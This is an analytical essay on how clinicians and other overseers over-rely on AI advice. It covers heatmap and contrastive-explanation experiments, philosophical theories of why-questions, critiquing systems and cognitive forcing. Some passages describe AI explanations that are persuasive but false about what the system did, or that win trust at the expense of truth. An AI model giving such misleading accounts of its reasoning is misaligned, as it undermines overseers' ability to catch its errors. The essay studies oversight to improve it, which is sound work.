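The least experienced radiologists improved most with heatmaps. The rate at which they followed a wrong grade they had seen first fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced radiologists started at 30.0% and, with heatmaps, still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases. However, each experience group had only two people, and the gap between juniors and seniors before the heatmaps was about seven readings out of 60.

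Even without heatmaps, these radiologists followed wrong output much less often than the physicians in the X-ray experiment seem to have. This rate evidently depends on the task, the people and how plausible the error is. Because medicine has no standard rate of automation bias, an experiment that tests a new kind of explanation needs its own comparison group.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that the explanations differed in whether they revealed the error. In Milan, the researchers altered the AI's grade, and AuntMinnieEurope mentions no matching change to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps still reflected the original output, a radiologist could have seen a raised grade beside a heatmap that did not support it. Such a clue is less likely when a model makes its own mistake, because the same processing produces both the wrong grade and the heatmap. In the X-ray experiment, by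 contrast, three radiologists had prepared the explanations by hand to imitate a high-performing system, so the physicians who received wrong advice also received a competent illustration of it.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation or with both. Three experienced radiologists had separately rated how clinically accurate each explanation was.

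Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but the averages combined effects in opposite directions. When the advice was wrong, a poor explanation helped participants notice the error, while one that looked sound misled them. An explanation can describe the image accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. When a good heatmap accompanied wrong advice, or a poor one accompanied right advice, participants were 4.9% less accurate than with no explanation.

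This accounts for the Milan and X-ray results better than it does for the findings of Jabbour and colleagues, whose heatmaps exposed the error but made little difference. That may be because the readers were different. A breast radiologist can look at a coloured region and judge directly whether the tissue is suspicious, while a hospital doctor who sees coloured bones must work out what the model has learned. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that a heatmap shows which part of the image the model relied on but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Pesapane advises treating the heatmap as a prompt to look again, which may be how the Milan radiologists used it.

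The heatmap session always came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice and had worked with an AI that made frequent errors. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from familiarity with the cases or growing suspicion of the AI rather than from the heatmaps. The study could not measure how much, because it had no group that read the mammograms a third time without heatmaps.

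The benefit also looks smaller after adjustment. Heatmaps multiplied the adjusted odds of following a wrong grade that came first by 0.56. Applied to the original rate of 36.1%, that ratio gives about 24%, a reduction of a third rather than a half. A reduction of a third in the harm that Jabbour and colleagues measured would be about 3.8 points, well inside their confidence interval. The two studies measured different things, but their findings conflict less than the headline results suggest.

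Where they disagree, the trial by Jabbour and colleagues deserves more weight, because it was randomised and had 457 participants. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They classed any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include the Milan study. Explanations that highlight influential features, as heatmaps do, were more often linked to better opinions of the AI, but their relationship to decisions and automation bias was unclear. Explanations based on examples or medical concepts had more promising results in several studies.

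A fairer test of heatmaps would use the model's own errors and randomise the order of the sessions. It would also include cancers that the AI failed to mark, since clinicians have the least reason to question those errors.

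## Explanation as an answer to a question

The heatmaps in these experiments were the same whatever the clinician wanted to know. A radiologist who has graded a finding 2 and sees the software suggest 4 wants to know specifically why 4 rather than 2. Since the 1960s, philosophers have studied what people are asking for with such questions and what counts as an answer. Their work gives good reasons to expect a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this rather than that?", to be more relevant than a list of influential features. It gives weaker reasons to expect such an explanation to expose a wrong grade, because asking why something is so presupposes that it is so.

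### Why-questions and whether-questions

The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger treated explaining as answering a particular kind of question. Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the field, describes how in 1962 Bromberger compared the question of how high Mount Kilimanjaro is with the question of why kettles hum just before the water boils. He knew neither answer, but he could list the candidates for the height, which in feet had to be a number between 100 and 30,000. For the kettle, he already had reason to reject every answer he could think of. He called this state a p-predicament, in which people believe that a question has a right answer but see a decisive objection to every answer they can think of.

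Nobody can be in a p-predicament about whether it is raining, because anyone who understands the question has already thought of both answers. The same is true of a choice from a fixed list, such as "Is this finding a 2 or a 4?" The radiologist knows the possible grades and needs evidence to decide between them. But the radiologist can be in a p-predicament about why the software graded the finding 4, if they see nothing in the image that could have led to that grade. An explanation of the software's grade would resolve the p-predicament without establishing which grade is right.

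Bromberger also argued, as summarised in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), that a why-question is a whether-question with "why" in front, and that it presupposes the answer to the whether-question is yes. "Why is this finding a 4?" presupposes that the answer to "Is this finding a 4?" is yes, but an overseer is there to answer that second question.

### A topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation

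Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, gave a fuller analysis, which identifies a why-question with three components:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the proposition that the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which specifies the kind of reason the questioner wants. For example, "Why does the blood circulate?" has one answer if the questioner wants a mechanism (the heart pumps it) and another if they want a function (it carries oxygen to the tissues).

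In the mammogram example, P is "this finding belongs in category 4", and X contains P and "this finding belongs in category 2". R might cover any feature of the image that bears on how suspicious the finding is. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". The software might answer that the finding belongs in category 4 rather than category 2 because its edge is irregular. This answer is true only if the finding belongs in category 4, does not belong in category 2 and has an irregular edge.

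The question therefore presupposes that its topic is true, that nothing else in the contrast class is true, and that at least one relevant reason is true. According to van Fraassen, the question arises only in a context where background knowledge implies the first two and does not rule out the third. It does not arise for a radiologist who has just graded the finding 2, because the radiologist does not accept that the finding is a 4. The right response is "It isn't a 4", which denies something the question presupposes and is what van Fraassen calls a correction.

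Even a question that does arise may have no answer. Cross and Roelofsen (2013), in an encyclopedia entry on questions, imagine ten people with untreated syphilis, one of whom develops paresis, a brain disease that syphilis can cause. If chance alone determines who develops it, nothing explains why this person did and the other nine did not. Many language models generate text partly at random, so there may be no reason why a model gave one answer rather than another that was almost as likely, though it may still produce an explanation when a user asks for one.

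Van Fraassen also proposed, though with less confidence, ways to evaluate an answer, such as asking how likely the stated reason is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether a better answer is available. Suppose that 60% of findings of a certain kind belong in category 2 and 20% in category 4, but among those with irregular edges, 10% belong in category 2 and 70% in category 4. An irregular edge then changes the odds from 3:1 in favour of category 2 to 7:1 in favour of category 4, so it is a good reason to prefer category 4. If the radiologist looks and sees a smooth edge, the answer fails, even though an irregular edge would have been a good reason.

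Van Fraassen says that one must set aside the knowledge that the topic is true when judging how strongly a reason favours it. Otherwise the topic is already certain, and no reason can make it more likely. Similarly, a radiologist should ask what irregular edges generally indicate, without counting the grade on the screen as evidence.

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that this theory puts no limits on the relevance relation, so almost anything could count as an answer to almost any why-question. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, recount their main example. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the relevance relation is the influence of the stars. A true description of the planets' positions would then count as a relevant answer.

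Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen does set a limit. Accepted science determines which factors are relevant, and the questioner's interests only select among them, so the right response to the astrological question is to reject it. Kitcher and Salmon argue that any such limit would commit van Fraassen to an objective virtue of theories beyond fitting what people observe, which he would not accept.

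The reply works for scientists who share a body of accepted theory, but the objection still matters for AI, because the designer of an explanation tool chooses the relevance relation. For example, the biased model tested by Jabbour and colleagues responded to signs of old age when diagnosing pneumonia. If any feature that raised the model's score counts as relevant, low bone density could be a correct answer to why the model diagnosed pneumonia in a patient, but no doctor would accept it as evidence of infection in that patient's lungs. A clinician therefore needs to know whether a stated reason is relevant to the model's behaviour, to the patient's condition or to both.

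### Fact, foil and the difference between them

In the question "why P rather than Q?", the philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. The foil makes the question more precise. For example, many things about the image could have led to a grade other than 4, but far fewer could have led to a 2, the foil in "why a 4 rather than a 2?" In *Making a Difference*, Lipton calls this a "limited negation", a term he borrows from Alan Garfinkel.

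Under Lipton's difference condition, to explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Suppose Smith develops paresis and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis, but not if Jones had it too, even though it is a cause of Smith's paresis in both cases.

The explanation also depends on the foil. An irregular edge may explain why a finding is a 4 rather than a 2, because a benign finding would usually have a smooth edge. It does not explain why the finding is a 4 rather than a 5, the category for findings highly likely to be cancer, because those also tend to have irregular edges. A heatmap that highlights the edge looks the same whichever contrast the radiologist has in mind.

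Some philosophers, including Ruben and Temple, consider contrasts an unnecessary complication because they think "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?" Cross and Roelofsen report a reply by Risjord, which the mammogram can illustrate. A finding in category 4 is in neither category 2 nor category 5, so "4 and not 2" and "4 and not 5" are true in the same circumstances. If the objection were right, "why 4 rather than 2?" and "why 4 rather than 5?" would have the same answer, but they do not.

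The difference condition works best when there are two real cases to compare. If the software graded one mass 4 and another in the same breast 2, the radiologist can look for a cause present in only one of them. The question "Why is this mass a 4 rather than a 2?" concerns only one mass, and Lipton admits that his condition does not deal neatly with such questions. But he observes that a real case can stand in for the situation in which the fact did not occur. The comparison then holds fixed everything the two cases share, including similarities the questioner has not noticed.

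A tool could apply this idea by showing a similar mammogram that the software graded 2. The choice of comparison would determine which differences the radiologist noticed. Two real scans usually differ in several ways, some of which favour a higher grade and some a lower one. Lipton leaves open how to explain a contrast in that situation.

### What would have changed the grade

James Woodward's account of explanation centres on questions about what would have happened if things had been different. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) summarises the view of causes behind this account, in which X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or its probability. To find out whether the irregular edge caused the grade of 4, an engineer could smooth the edge in the image, leave everything else unchanged and run the software again. If the grade falls to 2, the edge made the difference.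 Woodward also prefers causes that keep their effect when background conditions change, so the engineer should repeat the test on other patients' scans and on images from other machines.

Of these accounts, Woodward's is the easiest to test on software, because an engineer can rerun a program as often as needed. If smoothing the edge in the image changes the grade, the engineer learns that the software responds to the edge, but not what is in the breast. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, the chat interface that lowered participants' RSR offered what-if answers like this alongside other explanations, so the result does not show the effect of the what-if answers alone.

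### How these ideas reached explainable AI

Miller, a computer scientist, introduced this work to researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make AI decisions understandable. He argued that most of them relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences to give them a better basis.

Miller drew four main conclusions. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they do not state the alternative. They select one or two causes from many, with some bias in the choice. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also explain things to each other, often in conversation, and adapt what they say to what they think the other person believes.

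His running example is an imaginary program that identifies spiders, insects and similar animals in pictures. A user asks why it labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. It does not need to mention eyes or wings. The user then asks how it counted the legs, and the program highlights them on the image. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it cites the examples in its training data.

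This exchange combines two parts of an interrogative explanation, a contrast and questions from the user. It depends on the software having the foil. Miller notes that people are good at inferring a foil from wording and tone, but software might have to prompt the user for it. If the radiologist has recorded a 2, the software already has the foil. A radiologist with no grade in mind may only ask "Why 4?", and the software would have to guess which alternative to address.

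Miller's case for contrastive explanation rests mainly on how people explain things to each other, and people do not always explain things in order to help others find mistakes. As he points out, the person giving an explanation may want to win trust while the person receiving it wants to understand. In that case, the explainer may do better with a convincing explanation than with the true one. A system that copied human explanations closely could also copy their persuasiveness, which is a drawback if its user is supposed to catch its errors. (Miller's later proposal, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option and recommends none.)

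### Explaining a grade and justifying it

Suppose that the animal in Miller's example is really a beetle, and that the program has counted its two antennae as legs. "Because it has eight legs" then correctly explains the program's label, even though the animal has only six. The user asked a contrastive question and received a proper contrastive answer, but can't detect the mistake from the answer's form.

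The question "Why 4 rather than 2?" has the same ambiguity. If it is about the patient, it presupposes that the finding is a 4, which is what the radiologist must check. A radiologist who disagrees with the grade can still reasonably ask it about the software, because then it presupposes only that the software gave a 4. But the answer explains the software's output without showing whether it is right. A radiologist who takes that answer to be about the patient has accepted the grade without checking it.

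Miller separates explaining a decision, which means giving its actual causes, from justifying it, which means showing why it is a good decision. An explanation can do one without the other. If the software gave a 4 because it misclassified a smooth edge as irregular, "the software classified the edge as irregular" explains the grade but does not justify it. If the edge really is irregular but the software relied only on a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans, an explanation that cites the edge would justify the 4, but it would be false about what the software did.

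The false explanation may not harm the patient with the irregular edge, but it could harm the next patient from the same hospital, whose scan has the same label and a smooth edge. A radiologist deciding on one case therefore mainly needs a justification, while a hospital deciding whether to keep using the software needs to know what the software's grades actually depend on.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends a larger role for explanations in judging whether a decision is justified. He argues that an explanation can be useful here without being complete, or even wholly faithful to the system's internal workings. An explanation is often good enough if it gives reasons that resemble the beliefs and goals people cite to explain their own actions, and if it lets people track how the system behaves. People routinely judge a court's decision by its stated reasons,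 although they cannot see what went on in the judge's brain.

Zerilli is right that a stated reason gives people something to assess, but they still have to assess it. "It is a 4 because the edge is irregular" justifies the grade only if the edge is irregular and irregular edges warrant a 4. If the software supplies both the reason and the only evidence for it, the radiologist is still relying entirely on the software.

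Philosophers disagree about how far an explanation counts as evidence for what it explains. Van Fraassen holds that a theory's power to explain is a reason to use it but no additional reason to believe it. Lipton gives explanation a larger role in finding the truth. He argues that people often discover causes by asking what would best explain a contrast in the evidence, a method called inference to the best explanation.

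That method starts from something already known. A radiologist might ask why a mass has an irregular edge rather than a smooth one. The question assumes only that the edge is irregular, which the radiologist can confirm by looking. Cancer would explain the irregular edge, but so might a scar from earlier surgery, and evidence such as the patient's records may help the radiologist judge which is more likely. A tool that explains why a finding is graded 4 starts from the grade instead, so its explanation assumes what the evidence should establish.

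### Questioning a source that can be wrong

Jaakko Hintikka's interrogative model of inquiry is better suited to an overseer because it allows for false answers. In this model, inquirers draw conclusions from what they accept and question a source, which may be a witness, an instrument or nature. They may ask a question only after establishing what it presupposes. If the source can be wrong, they may set aside an answer and any conclusions that depend on it, then restore the answer if later evidence supports it. Cross and Roelofsen note that Hintikka and Halonen developed a theory of why-questions within this model in 1995.

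A radiologist who followed the model could begin by asking why the software gave a 4, and learn that it detected an irregular edge. They would not begin with "Why is this a 4?", because nobody has yet established that it is. They would then use another source to answer a whether-question, by checking whether the edge is irregular on a magnified view. If it looks smooth, the radiologist sets aside the software's answer and the grade that depended on it. If an ultrasound later shows an irregular edge, the radiologist can restore both.

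Under this model, the source of the answer matters as much as the wording of the question. If the radiologist asks the software whether it is sure about the edge, the fault that produced its first answer may also produce its second. The magnified view and the ultrasound are better checks because they do not depend on the software's reading of the image.

This also suggests the best defence of contrastive explanations, which is that they can show an overseer where to look. Lipton gives the example of a car belching black smoke. A complete account of the causes would do little to help its owner, because many of them, such as the supply of fuel, also make the car run normally. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to identify the part that needs repair.

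In the same way, the explanation "4 rather than 2 because of the irregular edge" directs the radiologist to one feature among the many in a mammogram. If the software has misread the edge, the radiologist may see the error with a quick look. The explanation can therefore make checking easier, even though it provides no independent evidence for the grade. This could reduce weak automation bias, in which people fail to look.

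The defence works only if the error is where the explanation points. If the software has read the edge correctly but has no record of the patient's surgery, the radiologist will look at the edge, find it irregular and become more confident in a grade that may still be wrong. The overseer must also be able to check the stated reason.

Contrastive explanations help least with omission errors. When the software marks nothing on a scan, a radiologist can still ask why it didn't mark a particular area. But radiologists can only ask about an area they have noticed, and those who miss a cancer often haven't noticed the area it is in.

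## Explaining the difference between the AI's answer and the user's

A contrastive explanation needs a foil, such as the radiologist's 2. Software can obtain one by having the user answer first or by predicting the user's answer. Experiments suggest that people do better work when software comments on their answer, and learn more when it contrasts its answer with a likely human one. But in the experiment that measured over-reliance directly, people who received contrastive explanations accepted as many of the AI's mistakes as people who received one-way explanations.

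### Software that comments on the user's answer

A critiquing system is a program that takes in a problem and the user's proposed solution, and returns comments on that solution. Ordinary advisory software takes in only the problem and returns a solution of its own. According to *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (2009), the comments may suggest improvements, point out risks, or set out alternatives and their merits.

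Early designers adopted this arrangement partly because doctors disliked being told what to do. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for Canada's defence research agency, describes ONCOCIN, a medical program that originally proposed a treatment plan. Doctors complained most often about having to override the program's plan, which might differ only slightly from their own. The designers therefore had the doctor enter a plan first, and then had the program check whether any difference was worth mentioning.

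ONCOCIN uses differential critiquing, in which the program works out its own solution and comments on how the user's differs. An analytical critic instead checks the user's solution against a set of rules without solving the problem itself, as a spelling checker flags errors without being able to write the document.

Differential critiquing is closer to a contrastive explanation, but Irandoust identifies several weaknesses in it. When a problem has several good solutions, the program may criticise a sound one merely because it differs from its own. If the user took a fundamentally different approach, the program can report that its own solution works well but cannot explain why the user's is worse. Users may also start to make their work resemble the program's. An analytical critic does not put forward its own solution, but it detects only the kinds of error its designers anticipated.

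A differential critic also has nothing to say about a mistake that it shares with the user, who may take its silence as approval.

### Tests in blood banks

The most encouraging results come from blood banks, where technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a program that monitored technologists as they worked and pointed out possible errors. According to Irandoust, the program looked for steps done wrongly, steps left out and gaps in the overall procedure. It also checked whether the conclusion fitted the test data and was plausible given how common each antibody is. For example, an Rh-negative patient very rarely has the antibody anti-E alone.

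Technologists who used AIDA misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four test cases than a group without computer support. They also did better in a case where the program lacked some of the knowledge it needed, although this was only a trend. Even that trend is unusual, because pilots and clinicians with a faulty aid have typically done worse than those with no aid.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, also compared critiquing with automation in a pilot study of 32 certified technologists. The computer either completed parts of the analysis on request or critiqued technologists who did the whole analysis themselves. Automating parts of the task led to 29% more errors.

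It is unclear which cases the extra errors occurred in. The paper's abstract gives 29% as the overall increase. Irandoust, describing what appears to be the same experiment 14 years before the paper's date, gives 29% as the increase in misdiagnoses on a case beyond the computer's knowledge, and reports no significant difference on the others. Irandoust's version would be stronger evidence about automation bias, because critiquing would have helped on the case where the computer was unreliable. But it would rest on a single case and 32 people, so a handful of diagnoses could account for the difference.

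Guerlain and colleagues think the technologists benefited because they had done the task themselves, which gave them a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. Irandoust cites a related study in which people at every level of competence made more errors with partial automation when the computer's knowledge was inappropriate. Some probably lacked the knowledge to see that the computer was using the wrong strategy, while those whose knowledge matched the computer's may have relied on it too heavily.

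These experiments support having people work through a case before the computer comments, but they provide less evidence about contrastive explanations. The critiquing design changed both who did the analysis and what information the computer gave technologists. Most of AIDA's checks were also analytical, so technologists often learned about a flaw in their own reasoning rather than why the computer favoured another answer.

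### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

A comparison with the user's answer can also fail if people judge advice by where it seems to come from. Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied this with air traffic controllers, who keep aircraft safely apart. They recorded how each controller resolved a set of traffic conflicts, then disguised the same conflicts and presented either the controller's own solution or a colleague's different one as advice from automation.

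Controllers accepted advice more often when it matched their own earlier solution, but they still rejected a sizeable minority of their own solutions when these were presented as the automation's. Some may have distrusted the automation. They may also have been inconsistent, and would have solved the same conflict differently on another day regardless of where the advice came from.

Inconsistency would be a problem for software that tries to infer a user's view from past decisions, because it would sometimes contrast the AI's answer with one the user no longer favoured. The controllers' preference for familiar solutions is also a poor safeguard against automation bias, because people who accept advice that resembles their own thinking will readily accept an error they would have made themselves.

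### Predicting the user's answer

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to contrast the AI's answer with the user's likely answer without making users answer first, since earlier research had found that people dislike receiving AI advice after they have decided. Many existing systems contrast the AI's answer with the alternative the AI ranked closest to it. The researchers argued that a person may have a different alternative in mind, so they built a separate model of human choices to predict it.

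Participants chose the best of seven forms of exercise for a fictional person. One such person, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates, and the screen also shows that many people would choose resistance training. According to the explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The one-way version lists everything that makes pilates suitable, including its intensity and setting, and mentions no alternative.

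Four components produce the contrastive explanation. A task model scores every exercise for Natalie and supplies the AI's answer (the "fact"), here pilates. A human model predicts what an average layperson would choose (the "foil"), here resistance training. A contrast module identifies how the two exercises differ, and a language model (GPT-4 in the experiment) turns those differences into a short explanation, adding common knowledge such as that pilates involves stretching.

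The task model and human model both score an exercise by how well it fits the person on seven dimensions, which cover intensity, goals and preferences. They differ in how much weight they give each dimension. The researchers derived the task model's weights from the rankings of an exercise scientist, and the human model's weights from the choices of online workers. The contrast module then calculates:

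Δg = w ∘ g(x, fact) − w ∘ g(x, foil)

Here x is the person, g is the list of scores for how well an exercise fits that person, and w is the list of expert weights. The symbol ∘ means the module multiplies each score by the weight for the same dimension. A positive result means the fact is better on that dimension, a negative result means the foil is better, and the explanation leaves out dimensions where the result is zero.

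An invented version of Natalie's case, cut down to three dimensions, shows the calculation:

| | Muscle | Flexibility | Indoor setting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert weight | 2 | 3 | 1 | |
| Fit of pilates | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | |
| Fit of resistance training | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Weighted score of pilates | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted score of resistance training | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Difference (Δg) | −1 | +3 | 0 | +2 |

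The explanation would mention that resistance training is better for muscle and pilates is better for flexibility, and would omit the indoor setting. Suppose laypeople give muscle a weight of 4 and the other two dimensions a weight of 1 each. They would score resistance training at 5 and pilates at 4, so the human model predicts that they would choose resistance training.

The human weights affect only the choice of foil. The formula applies the expert weights to both exercises, so the explanation compares them entirely by the AI's standards. The explanation given to Natalie's adviser doesn't mention that laypeople tend to give muscle more weight than experts do, or address whether they might be right to. If the AI's weights are wrong, the comparison will have the same fault as the recommendation.

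### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes for the same case, for example "Pilates rather than resistance training, because it does more for flexibility". A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have led to a different outcome, for example "If Natalie had not wanted to become more flexible, the AI would have suggested resistance training". In the invented example, removing flexibility lowers the score of pilates to 2 and leaves resistance training at 3, so both explanations are true.

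When there are more than two options, the two kinds of explanation can differ. Counterfactual explanations usually give the smallest change that alters the output, and that change may lead to an option the user never considered. A small change to Natalie's preferences might make the AI suggest swimming, which would not explain why it had ranked pilates above resistance training. Similarly, the smallest change that lowers a mammogram's grade from 4 might lower it to 3, while the radiologist wants to know why it isn't a 2.

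When there are only two options, any change that reverses the decision must lead to the foil, the alternative with which the decision is compared. Suppose a lender refuses a loan because the applicant's income is £2,000 below its minimum. That shortfall explains why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, and it also shows what change would have led to approval. Buçinca and colleagues therefore note that the distinction between these two kinds of explanation is less clear in tasks with two options.

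The loan experiment by He and colleagues used a task of this kind, so its explanations of what would reverse a prediction were in effect contrastive too. People who had these explanations in the chat interface still changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

### More learning, but no fewer accepted errors

To test their explanations, Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned 628 online participants to five groups. One group had no AI, and another received recommendations with one-way explanations. Two groups received recommendations with contrastive explanations, which used a predicted foil in one group and a randomly chosen one in the other. The last group chose an exercise before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the explanation then used their choice as the foil.

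Participants first answered five questions without help, then 14 with the support their group received, and finally another five without help. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It was right on ten of the 14 questions, or 71.4%, while unaided people in earlier trials were right about 30% of the time. The study measured learning as the share of correct answers on the final five questions, adjusted for participants' scores on the first five.

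| Group | Learning | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | not applicable |
| One-way explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Contrastive, after the user's own answer | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Participants learned significantly more from contrastive explanations with a predicted foil than from one-way explanations. The difference was about 0.4 of a question on a five-question test, a modest but useful gain from 14 short exercises. They also learned more with a predicted foil than with a random one, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The researchers suggest that even a random foil was a fairly reasonable option in this task, so the quality of the foil might matter more in medicine, where a random treatment could be absurd.

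Contrastive explanations based on the user's own answer did not produce significantly more learning than one-way explanations. This is surprising, since the software had each participant's actual answer. Participants who saw these explanations also felt less competent, less in control and less connected to the AI than those whose explanations used a predicted answer. But learning did not differ significantly between these two groups, so the experiment does not show that people learn more when the software predicts their answer than when it asks for it.

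All three contrastive groups learned significantly more than the group without AI, whereas the one-way group did not. These comparisons may be slightly biased in favour of the AI groups. The researchers excluded 172 of the 800 people they recruited, mostly under rules meant to remove inattentive participants, and one of those rules removed people with very low accuracy only if they had AI support. That rule matters less when comparing one explanation with another.

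The benefits also varied between people. With a predicted foil, people who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking got 52% of the final questions right, compared with 42% for those who scored low. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, so asking overseers whether an explanation had improved their skills would be a poor way to find out.

With AI support, participants given one-way explanations were right 58% of the time. Those given contrastive explanations were right 56% of the time when the AI's answer was compared with a prediction of theirs, and 57% when it was compared with the answer they had already given. Neither figure differed significantly from 58%. Over-reliance was almost the same in all four AI groups. These results make a large reduction in over-reliance unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one because each participant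 saw only four wrong recommendations.

Some participants would have chosen the AI's wrong exercise anyway, because the researchers had designed it to be a likely human error, so accuracy shows the harm more clearly. On questions where the AI was wrong, people with AI support answered correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Participants rejected roughly 40% of the wrong recommendations, but then usually chose another wrong exercise. An overseer who only has to stop a bad action could still do some good by rejecting it, but one who has to supply the correct answer needs more help.

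### Why learning did not protect them

When the AI was wrong, its explanation still supported its answer. The researchers created each error by having the AI recommend the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose. In the group with predicted foils, the software then compared that exercise with the next most likely wrong choice. For Natalie, the AI might have recommended resistance training over boxing and explained, truthfully, that boxing was too strenuous for her. A participant would have learned something about boxing and become more confident in resistance training, without being reminded that pilates was an option.

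Over-reliance did not fall, and Buçinca and colleagues think this may be because participants compared two poor choices and settled on the better one. The facts in the explanations were true, so checking them would not have exposed the error. Kayser and colleagues similarly found that, with chest X-rays, explanations that looked sound misled doctors when the diagnosis was wrong.

However, a weak foil cannot be the whole reason. In the group that answered first, the foil was the participant's own choice. People without AI were right on 29% of the questions where the AI was wrong, so this foil was probably correct fairly often, yet over-reliance was no lower. Earlier studies had found that people resist wrong advice better if they commit to an answer first, a form of cognitive forcing. The researchers suggest that explaining why the participant's choice was inferior may have been persuasive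 enough to cancel that benefit. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, because no group answered first and then always received a one-way explanation.

Some participants in that group must also have started with the same wrong answer as the AI. The software had no difference to explain to them, so it gave them a one-way explanation that supported their choice, which reinforced the error.

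Even successful learning might not have changed what participants did. They learned gradually over the 14 questions, and the AI's errors were randomly placed, so they met some errors before they had learned much. By the end, participants in the best group could answer 47% of questions correctly by themselves, compared with the AI's 71.4%, so they would usually have done better to follow the AI than their own judgement. To override it successfully, they needed to recognise when it was wrong, which is a different skill from knowing more about exercise in general.

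Better skills could still help people catch errors later. The final five questions came immediately afterwards and were answered without AI, so they did not test whether the learning lasted or helped people resist wrong advice. An experiment could test this by bringing the AI back after a delay, having it make new mistakes, and comparing over-reliance between people who had learned from contrastive and one-way explanations.

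Buçinca and colleagues recommend showing contrastive explanations when the AI is confident in its decision. This would avoid making low-confidence answers more persuasive, but it would not help when the AI is confident and wrong. They also warn that explanations that teach well could spread misinformation if they are wrong. An overseer who had learned a false belief from the AI might give the same wrong answer as the AI on the next case, even before seeing the AI's answer, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

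## Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's

An overseer's agreement with an AI is independent evidence only if the overseer would have given the same answer without it. A radiologist who sees a suggested grade of 4 before studying the mammogram can no longer find out what they would have thought unaided. Designers have tried to preserve the unaided judgement by asking for the user's answer before showing the AI's, delaying the AI's advice, or showing it only on request.

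All three are forms of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the user think before they can accept AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, pauses during diagnosis, and having a doctor consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. The reasoning is that people make most decisions by quick habit and think slowly only when something prompts them to. Users who habitually follow an AI may not read its explanations, in which case better explanations would not help.

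### A test of the three designs

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three designs in an experiment with 199 online participants. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something that had less carbohydrate but tasted similar. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. In these cases, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the one with the second most. Participants could notice the mistake by looking carefully at the photograph.

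In the forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the AI's advice, or clicked a button to see it. Other participants either saw the advice and its explanation immediately or had no AI. The table covers participants' choices of which ingredient to remove on questions where the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
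| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Immediate advice lowered participants' accuracy on these questions by 41 points, and cognitive forcing recovered 19 of them. This is a large improvement, but participants would still have done much better without the AI. When the researchers counted both choices, the removal and the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, and the difference was not significant.

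Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. Participants removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with immediate advice. Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, so these averages imply that it lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that recording an answer works better than waiting for advice or asking for it.

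Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice. On average, they did not trust or like these designs significantly less, but lower trust and liking were associated with better performance on the questions where the AI was wrong. An organisation that lets its overseers choose the interface they prefer may therefore get one that offers little protection against the AI's errors.

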